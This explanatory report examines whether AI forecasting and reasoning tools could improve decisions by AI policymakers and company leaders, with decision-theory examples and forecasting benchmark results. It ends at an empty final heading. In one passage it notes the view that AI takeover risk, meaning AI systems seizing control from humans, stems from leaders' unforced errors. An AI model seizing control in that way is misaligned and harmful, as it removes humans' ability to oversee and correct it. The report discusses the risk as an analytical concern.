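# AI reasoning tools for policymakers and AI company leaders: can they change how AI develops?

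## What is the proposal, and what has to hold for it to work?

AI reasoning tools are programs that help a person forecast events, analyse a situation, compare options or deliberate with others. Most run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Governments and companies have long paid people to do this work, but a small group of researchers and funders now argues that AI can do much of it faster and more cheaply. They also argue that the tools matter most for the people whose choices shape AI: ministers, senior officials, and the chief executives and board members of AI companies. They hope that leaders who understand their situation better will steer AI development better and so lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

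The fullest statement of the proposal is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It covers "epistemic" tools, which help people work out what is true or likely, and coordination tools, which help groups reach and keep agreements. It also covers tools against particular hazards, such as software that screens for pandemic pathogens, but these have less to do with how leaders reason. Forethought wanted perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk to focus on AI applications like all of these immediately, and thought the share could reasonably exceed half later. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, draws heavily on Forethought's essay but is more cautious. 80,000 Hours recommends the work to only a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people,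 because it thinks nobody yet knows which projects will be useful.

Funders have put some money into the idea. Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend twelve weeks of 2025 on prototypes. The foundation said it worried that leaders "may be disoriented, misunderstand the situation, or fail to coordinate". According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects continued afterwards, some with the foundation's support. Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, offered grants of $100,000 to $1 million in its *Request for proposals: AI for forecasting and sound reasoning*. The offer added to a line of forecasting grants whose value people in the field dispute.

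### The tools

The simplest idea is a tool that makes forecasts on request. In Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a user types a question as if into a search engine, such as how good British AI will be in two years. That question has no checkable answer, so the software first turns it into several checkable questions, such as whether a British company will have a model in the top ten of a named ranking by a given date. It then looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for recent evidence, and returns probabilities with a note on how the checkable questions might miss what the user meant. Forethought judged in February 2026 that existing systems were already comparable to strong human forecasters, but warned that they often fail to recognise unfamiliar situations. Some of the most important questions are about such situations, where past cases help least.

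Scenario software starts from a situation and a possible action, such as a minister's plan to license the most capable AI models. It simulates how companies and governments might respond, while a "game master" program decides what each move leads to. After hundreds of runs, it reports how often each outcome came up and which moments most affected the result. A simpler product already exists. The developer of *Deep Future*, whose research the Future of Life Foundation supported, describes an agent that finishes a multi-day strategic analysis in 15 minutes. Speed is easier to demonstrate than accuracy. Forethought concedes that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the game master would affect every result. Leaders might also lose something by not doing the exercise themselves. A foresight practitioner, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*,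 argued that much of the benefit comes from bringing the relevant people together to think about the future, and that few may read the output anyway.

Automated analysis of public sources does the work of an investigative journalist or an open-source intelligence analyst. If an AI company announced that it was delaying a model for safety reasons, a user could click on the claim to see the company's incentives, its record on similar promises, and two or three rival explanations, with the evidence for each. This approach is limited because the facts needed to determine which explanation is right are often private, and companies may publish more selectively once they know that software is analyzing what they publish.

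Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI mediator for group deliberation that interviews each member in private, maps where they agree and differ, and revises a proposal until most members find it acceptable. The Habermas Machine, a 2024 research system that drafts statements of a group's common ground, already does a version of this. Negotiation software would go further by giving each party an AI delegate to brief. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral system that can process secrets without revealing them. Two AI companies that would each slow down if the other did might use such a system to find terms that neither would risk raising in person. Forethought says the security needed for such high-stakes uses is not possible today.

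### How people make and score forecasts

A forecast here means a probability attached to an event that will clearly happen or not. A forecaster has good calibration if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take someone who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not:

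(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these figures.)

Calibration alone is not very useful. If an event occurs in 30% of cases, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 90% in a quarter of the cases and 10% in the rest, if the event occurs at those rates in each group. Over many cases, the first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.09, where lower is better. Only the second forecaster helps a decision-maker see which cases to worry about.

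A group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. Two common ways to combine forecasts are prediction markets and prediction polls. In a market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 37 cents implies a probability of about 37%. In a poll, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them, often giving more weight to people with better records. Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and promoters of AI forecasting use them as the standard to match.

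Leaders mostly need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if they choose a particular policy. But a difference between two such forecasts may not be the policy's effect. Forecasters might put the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack next year at 15% with a licensing law and 12% without one, even if the law wouldn't increase the risk, because a government may be more likely to pass such a law when danger is already rising.

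Unlike a forecast, a scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and it may have no probability attached. It shows what could happen and what would cause it. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true as told. Scenarios and forecasts can be used together. Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, from the research institute RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts.

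### Why a few months might matter

Proponents largely accept the objection that companies will build good reasoning tools anyway because people will pay for them. Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, and expects a gain of only weeks or months for the most profitable ones. It thinks gains of many months or even years are possible for applications with less commercial demand. 80,000 Hours similarly expects traders to pay for financial forecasts but far fewer customers to pay for help with ethics.

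The main reason to speed up work on these tools is that it matters whether they arrive before the dangers they address. If AI capabilities are changing fast, even a short delay can make a tool too late. For example, a system for verifying agreements between AI companies is very valuable if it exists before anyone trains the model the agreement covers. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to longer periods. If AI improves how people find information and make decisions before it automates AI research, the world will be better equipped to handle that automation, which is the harder problem. Tools can also be built without anyone's permission, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires rivals to agree.

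On this argument, a small speed-up has a modest chance of producing a large benefit. Suppose the tool and the danger will arrive within two years of each other, with every gap in either direction equally likely. Bringing the tool forward by three months changes the order only if it would otherwise have arrived up to three months after the danger. That is 3 months out of a possible 48, or about 6% of cases. The chance shrinks if leaders take a year to adopt the finished tool.

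80,000 Hours gives COVID-19 vaccines as an example of such a lag, since the underlying mRNA technology had been shown to work by the mid-2000s and the vaccines came only in late 2020. However, COVID-19 only appeared at the end of 2019, and once governments badly wanted a vaccine, they had one within about a year. Much of that speed came from demand, and developers of reasoning tools can't assume that leaders will want the tools.

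### Whose reasoning has to improve

Some proponents want these tools to reach a few powerful people. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), wants to impress the leading AI companies and governments early, because they will have the best models when AI can do most human work and their decisions will matter most. He thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who do not want that outcome but underestimate its likelihood. He writes that his estimate of the risk would more than halve if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. That is one person's judgement, and it assumes that leaders who saw the danger could and would act on it. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a forum post, suggests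 that software which prompts reflection or warns of a likely mistake could be "extremely consequential" if a few key decision-makers used it.

Others want wide access, partly because they fear what a few people with superior foresight might do. 80,000 Hours argues that putting the tools in many hands would stop any one group gaining a dangerous advantage. Forethought adds that leaders find it harder to mislead people when many can see the same analysis. The two aims are compatible up to a point. Finnveden wants companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. But giving a chief executive a tool works by changing that person's mind, while wide access takes more steps, because many journalists and voters have to change their minds and then put pressure on the chief executive. Wide access does not, however, depend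 on the chief executive being interested in the tools. *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, another Forethought essay, leaves open whose reasoning matters most for a good outcome.

### The chain from tool to outcome

The direct route works only if five things hold: the tool is good, leaders use it, using it changes what they believe, their new beliefs change a decision, and that decision changes how AI develops. Each chance in the table assumes the steps above it have happened. The numbers are illustrative and fairly generous guesses.

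| What has to hold | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives good answers | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Leaders use it in their regular work | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Use changes what they believe | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Changed beliefs change a decision | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| The decision changes AI development | 0.5 | 0.032 |

No single step looks hopeless, but multiplying the probabilities in the table gives about 3%. Even if every step had a probability of 0.7, the total would be only 17%. Making the tool perfect would raise the total from 3.2% to 4%, while doubling the chance that it is used would raise it to 6.4%. If the chance of use were close to zero, use would be the binding constraint, meaning it would have to increase before improving anything else made a difference.

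This arithmetic can be too pessimistic. There are many leaders and many decisions, and fifty independent attempts at 3.2% each would give roughly an 80% chance of at least one success. The attempts would not be independent, though, because they would all involve the same tools and commercial pressures. Some tools can also skip the step of changing leaders' beliefs. Two chief executives who already think their race is dangerous need only terms that each can trust the other to keep. And a 3% chance of averting a catastrophe may be worth a lot of money if no available alternative does better.

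The proposal could fail in several ways. Leaders may not use the tools, however good they become. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* itself expects adoption and trust to become more of an obstacle as AI makes the tools easier to build. Leaders may also lack incentives more than information, so that a chief executive who fully understands the risks of racing still races for fear of losing to a competitor. Most seriously, the tools could make things worse even if every step of the proposal works, by making leaders overconfident, helping a small group outmanoeuvre everyone else, or speeding up the dangerous capabilities they were supposed to guard against.

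## When can a better forecast change a decision?

A forecast can improve a decision only if at least one possible result would lead the decision-maker to act differently. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before choosing. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, write it as:

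Value of information = E[V(q)] − V(p)

Here p is the person's current belief and q is their belief after learning the new information. V is the expected payoff of the best available action under a given belief, and E is the average over the possible findings, weighted by how likely each one is. The cost of getting the information is counted separately.

The value of a better forecast is never negative for someone whose choice affects nobody else, because that person can ignore it. It can be negative when rivals react to the information. De Lara and Gossner prove that the value is zero exactly when an action that is best now would still be best after every possible forecast.

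### A decision to release a model

Suppose the leader of an AI company can release a new model or delay it. All the numbers here are invented. Releasing gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 100 if it causes a disaster, while delaying gains 4 for certain. If the risk of disaster is r, then:

Release = 10 × (1 − r) − 100 × r = 10 − 110r

Delay = 4

Release and delay are worth the same when r is 6/110, or about 5.5%, and delay is better when the risk is higher. The leader currently puts the risk at 3%, which makes release worth 6.7, so the leader would release.

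Now suppose the leader can first commission a study, which has an 80% chance of lowering the estimated risk to 1% and a 20% chance of raising it to 11%. These average to 3%, as they must if the leader's current estimate is reasonable. At 1%, the leader releases and expects 8.9. At 11%, releasing would be worth −2.1, so the leader delays and gets 4.

Expected payoff with the study = 0.8 × 8.9 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.92

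The study is worth 7.92 − 6.7 = 1.22. All of that comes from the one case in five where the leader changes course.

A less informative study that could only move the estimate to 2% or 4% would be worth nothing, because the leader would release either way. But a leader who started at the 5.5% threshold would gain 0.55 from a study that moved the estimate one point up or down with equal chances. De Lara and Gossner find the same pattern in a model of a person buying insurance. In their numerical example, a person who thinks the chance of loss is well below about 33% buys no insurance, and slightly better information about the risk is worthless. At the threshold, even a little information has value. Above it, the person adjusts the amount of cover, and small improvements have some value, but less than at the threshold. By the same logic, a modest improvement in forecasting is most useful to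 leaders who are already close to changing their minds.

### When the same study is worth nothing

The leader may not bear the whole loss from a disaster. If the leader personally loses only 30 and the public bears the rest, release is worth 10 − 40r to the leader, and delay is better only if r is above 15%. The leader would then release whether the risk is 1% or 11%, so the study has no value to the leader. It would still matter to everyone else, because releasing at 11% is worth −2.1 when all the losses are counted.

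In another company, the leader may bear the whole loss but be unable to delay, perhaps because the board would replace the leader with someone who would release the model at once. In that case, even a perfect forecast can't help with this decision.

| Leader's situation | Delay is better above | Value of the study | Value of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the full loss of 100 | 5.5% | 1.22 | 3.12 |
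| Bears a loss of 30 | 15% | 0 | 1.02 |
| Cannot delay | No threshold | 0 | 0 |

A better study would help the first leader, the only one whose problem is missing information. The second leader has misaligned payoffs. Extremely good information could still change that leader's decision, because even a loss of 30 is worth avoiding if disaster is certain. But changing the payoffs may be easier. A liability law that raised the leader's personal loss above about 45 would make delay the better choice at an 11% chance of disaster. The third leader needs an alternative, such as a board that will accept a delay.

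Outsiders can't easily tell why a company releases a model after a worrying study. Its leader may have disbelieved the study, accepted a risk that falls mostly on others, or had no real choice. Evidence about what AI companies do has to distinguish between these explanations.

The example also assumes that the leader has a reliable conditional forecast for each action. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how decisions would change the outcome. Language models drafted the report under the researchers' direction.

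### Why leaders discount advice

So far the leader has believed the study. In practice, information usually comes from an adviser who may want a particular decision. Economists call advice "cheap talk" when giving it does not itself help or harm the adviser and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the decision-maker does not, sends a message, and is affected by the decision-maker's choice.

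In a simple version, the danger of an AI system lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The leader wants the strictness of the safeguards to match the danger, but the adviser wants them 0.1 stricter. If the leader believed exact reports, the adviser would report 0.6 when the danger was 0.5. The leader would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the adviser would exaggerate more, and the leader could no longer learn anything from exact reports.

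A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The leader responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is 0.2, the adviser wants safeguards of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser honestly says "low". The cutoff is 0.3 because at that point the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. The report is credible because, with only two categories, the adviser can't exaggerate slightly. If the adviser wanted safeguards only 0.05 stricter than the leader did, the report could have three credible categories. With a gap of 0.25 or more, even two would not be credible. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that advice can be more informative when the two people's aims are closer.

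MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that an adviser whose aims differ from the decision-maker's can still be fully honest whenever both would rank the actions in the same order if they knew the truth. In the release example, an adviser who counts a disaster as a loss of 300 wants to delay if the chance of disaster is above about 2%. That adviser and the leader still agree on what to do at 1% and at 11%, so the adviser can report the study honestly. An adviser who counts the loss as 1,000 wants to delay above about 0.6% and would report 11% whatever the study found. A leader who knows this ignores the report and releases at the original estimate of 3%, even when the study found 11%. Safety advocates might face this problem with a company leader who thinks they would oppose any release. AI tools don't remove the problem, because the company that builds a tool and the staff who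 choose its questions also have aims.

A track record helps when a leader isn't sure of an adviser's motives. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. But Sobel also identifies situations in which an adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation. An adviser who has been right on twenty minor questions could use that trust to mislead the leader on the question that matters most.

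Caring about reputation can also distort advice. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found that experts who want to appear well informed can at best convey the direction of their information, such as "riskier than you think", but not its strength. When one answer already seems very likely, they lean towards it and their advice conveys nothing. This is a serious problem for warnings about unlikely disasters, because the strength of the evidence matters and the expected answer is "no disaster".

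Forecasters also have barely any track record on the most important AI questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody could have a tested record on predicting artificial general intelligence, because it had not arrived. They define it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They add that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones.

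### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of an AI disaster is supposed to help prevent the disaster. That makes it harder to judge than a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, model a forecaster who privately knows the state of the world and a decision-maker who relies on the forecast to steer the outcome towards a target. The outcome is:

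y = θ + a + ε

Here θ is what the forecaster knows, a is the effect of the decision-maker's action, and ε is chance. The forecaster wants the smallest average squared error but doesn't know how strongly the decision-maker will respond.

Suppose a forecaster knows that there will be exactly 60 serious AI incidents next year if a ministry does nothing. The ministry wants none. There is a 50% chance that it will ignore the forecast and a 50% chance that it will take the number at face value and prevent that many incidents.

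| Forecast | Incidents if the ministry ignores it | Incidents if the ministry acts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 400 |
| 36 | 60 | 24 | 360 |

The forecast of 40 is unbiased, because the average outcome is 40. The forecast of 36 is too low on average, because the average outcome is then 42, but it has the smallest expected error. A higher forecast leads to a bigger response if the ministry acts, which makes the outcome less predictable. The forecaster therefore minimises the expected error by moving the forecast towards the ministry's target. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that some bias remains even when the decision-maker knows the forecaster is doing this, and that it disappears if the forecaster can predict the response exactly.

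Rewarding accuracy could therefore make the forecast less useful. If the ministry acts on a forecast of 36 incidents, 24 still happen. Acting on a forecast of 60 would have prevented every incident, but the forecast would then have looked badly wrong.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu found a pattern consistent with their model in the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts of inflation, which its policymakers use to set interest rates. They compared forecasts with actual inflation over successive ten-year windows. In the windows ending between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, inflation was about one percentage point higher when the forecast was one point higher. The relationship turned negative by the mid-2000s and had roughly vanished by the end of the data in 2016. If policymakers use forecasts to bring inflation back to target, actual inflation may have little connection with the forecast. Economists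 have usually explained such failures differently, as the result of forecasters being irrational or preferring to err in one direction. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that their explanation is the only one, and they can't tell from their statistics how much of the change it accounts for.

Other forecasts help cause what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible despite such effects, but also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that two companies will rush their releases could be accurate because it persuaded both to rush.

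A forecast's influence is as hard to measure as its accuracy. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes how the reported odds on the prediction market Polymarket that Joe Biden would leave the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his June debate to roughly 50% the next day. Donors and party officials could see the price, but they had also seen the debate, so measuring the price's effect would require knowing what they would have done without it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a forecast's effect on events depends on the forecaster's reach, so a traffic service with millions of users can change the traffic it predicts. An AI tool that many leaders relied on would likewise affect the events it forecast, and its accuracy would become harder to judge as its influence grew.

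### New options, new questions and hidden disagreement

The value-of-information formula takes the list of possible actions as given. A commenter on the forum post *Value of Information* says this assumption fails for career choices, for example, because listing the options is probably harder than picking one.

Suppose a tool helps the leader in the release example find a third option, a limited release that gains 8 whether or not the model is dangerous. Without the study, a leader who bears the full loss now expects 8 instead of 6.7. That improvement of 1.3 is slightly more than the 1.22 the study offered. The study is now worth only 0.72 to this leader, because the new option already avoids the danger. But a leader who bears a loss of only 30 would now switch to the limited release if the study put the chance of danger at 11%, so the study is worth 0.48 to that leader instead of nothing.

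*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) explains why adding options to a decision can raise or lower the value of information. Every kind of information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in a second only if the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision whose payoff is added on. If the leader could also use the study to decide how much to spend on emergency planning, the study's value for that decision would be added to its value for the release decision.

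A tool might also show that people are asking the wrong question. A company could spend months assessing whether a model is safe to release when the more urgent danger is that someone will steal it first. People can use the formula to value answering a question only after someone has thought of the question.

Agreement on a forecast can also hide a disagreement about values. Two board members might both accept an 11% risk and still vote differently because one counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and the other as a loss of 30. Another forecast would not settle their argument. Sarma and colleagues report that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. They want forecasting exercises to show whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. A tool that did this for a board could be useful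 even if it made no one's probabilities more accurate, but a Brier score would not measure that benefit.

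## Are AI tools good enough to advise on AI policy?

Most tests of AI advice compare predicted probabilities with later events, so the evidence is strongest for forecasting. There is much less evidence on an adviser's other tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects, choosing between proposals, or helping a divided group agree.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has run ForecastBench since 2024. Every two weeks it gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that software generates half of the questions from regularly updated data. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a given month. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030,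 come from prediction markets and similar platforms.

The institute compares AI systems with 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. In autumn 2025 the adjusted score was 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

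AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from three companies were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models.

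Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts were two years old and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

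Another problem is that the institute shows forecasters the current market price for each market question. Copying that price is a good strategy, and one early leader, GPT-4.5, did almost exactly that. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), calculates what copying alone would score. Epoch AI describes the scale as running from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Score, August 2026 |
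|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing that they could beat it. This matters for AI policy because many of the questions a minister would ask have no market price. The institute's test models also had no access to news, so their score of 51.5 doesn't show how well a system with a search engine would forecast without a market price. A high score on ForecastBench doesn't show this either.

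### Live tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions at about the same time. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck.

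| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means the professionals gave the right answer a probability about a fifth higher than the bots did. Nearly all of that gap disappeared within a year.

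These results apply to the best specialised systems. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points in the summer, so an official who bought a forecasting product without checking its record might get much worse advice. Four of the ten professionals also individually beat every bot.

Results are similar in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions. An AI system came third in spring 2026. By late August, bots held first place and four other top-ten places in the summer contest, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short, well-defined questions, and they are much cheaper. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars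 and takes several weeks per problem.

That is weaker evidence about whether AI tools can advise on AI policy than it seems, because few of the test questions would help anyone govern AI. In spring 2026 Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A company board might care about the OpenAI question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI system, criticizes such tests for including questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings.

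### Forecasting with an AI assistant

A leader is more likely to consult an AI tool than to obey it, so how accurately people forecast with AI also matters. In 2024 Schoenegger, Park and colleagues published an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant that used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, and was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A control group had an older model that gave no forecasts. Forecasts made with the assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

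A third group had an assistant instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. This assistant helped about as much as the superforecasting assistant, though the latter did better after the researchers excluded one unusual question. People may have gained mainly from seeing a capable model's forecast, whatever the reasoning behind it.

Later progress has changed what such an experiment would need to test. In 2024 the models forecast about as well as the people they were helping. By autumn 2025, about 20 entries on ForecastBench ranked above the median member of the public, so most people could do better by simply adopting a good system's forecast. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two helped when the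 people alone were better than the AI alone.

A simple formula may combine human and AI forecasts more reliably than a conversation does. In another 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models the median forecast of a human crowd. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and AI forecasts produced more accurate predictions. These studies don't show how a minister with strong views and little time would use a 2026 system.

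### Long horizons and rare disasters

Forecasters lack a track record on the most important AI questions and can't build one quickly, because many of those questions take decades to resolve or concern events that may never happen. In the earlier example, an AI company leader should release a model if the risk of disaster is 3% and delay if it is 11%. If the true risk is 3%, it would take roughly 70 comparable releases before Brier scores clearly favoured a forecaster who always said 3% over one who always said 11%. Collecting that evidence would mean risking disaster with each release, and the models would change long before anyone had it.

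Discussion does not reliably settle such questions either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. The institute paid for good arguments as well as accuracy, but the two groups hardly moved towards each other. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

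By 2025 the institute could score the tournament's short-term questions. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship with their long-term estimates of risk. Short-term accuracy therefore couldn't show which group to believe about extinction. It also wouldn't show whether to believe an AI system that matches superforecasters.

Both groups had also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025.

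### Forecasts of AI itself

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of its superforecasters earned that status in geopolitical tournaments, so their records are weak evidence of how well they forecast technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. The AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The median expert also gave a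 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065, and a government would prepare very differently for those two dates.

The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model. More than 80% of the growth that the median expert expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

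Panelists have also raised their expectations of AI's long-term impact. On a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8, superforecasters' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. New evidence should change forecasts, so one upward revision doesn't indicate an error. But forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly, since a good forecast already includes any change the forecaster can foresee.

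Alexander says human forecasters underestimate AI progress every year, and that AI forecasters make the same mistake. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Some experts he spoke to doubt that forecasters are unusually bad at predicting AI.

One possible cause is the habit of favoring the status quo, which usually improves forecasts. Metaculus, for example, instructs its own bots to give the status quo extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for forecasting elections and wars, but if AI capabilities are doubling every few months, it could make a tool too cautious about AI, the subject on which AI policymakers most need its help.

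### Predicting the effect of a policy

About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, and the institute expects to have a better measure within months.

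Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes, as in the earlier licensing example. To address this, an AI system could forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which people would not have the patience to work through but an AI system can forecast easily. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

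Such forecasts are hard to test because nobody can rerun history without a given law. The institute is therefore using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This should show whether AI systems can separate causes from coincidences in the game, but not whether they understand how an AI company would respond to regulation.

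Human forecasters also have little track record here. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters on what would happen under several hypothetical conditions. The survey helps locate disagreements, but it doesn't provide a proven human standard for AI tools to match.

### Judging safety research

Policymakers and company leaders also have to decide which work deserves money and staff. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers each scored them from 1 to 5 on their own. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

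Baig and colleagues estimate that before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs of proposals, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, when counting only judgements that researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimate that another researcher would agree on these 77% of the time.

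The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of those pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way. Most other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the top scorers on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, perhaps because models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question.

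The test may underestimate both the researchers and the model. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model had little time to reason and no web search. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the model could sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the researchers. Still, a funder who let one of these models choose between safety proposals would have almost no evidence that its choices were better than random.

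### Helping groups agree

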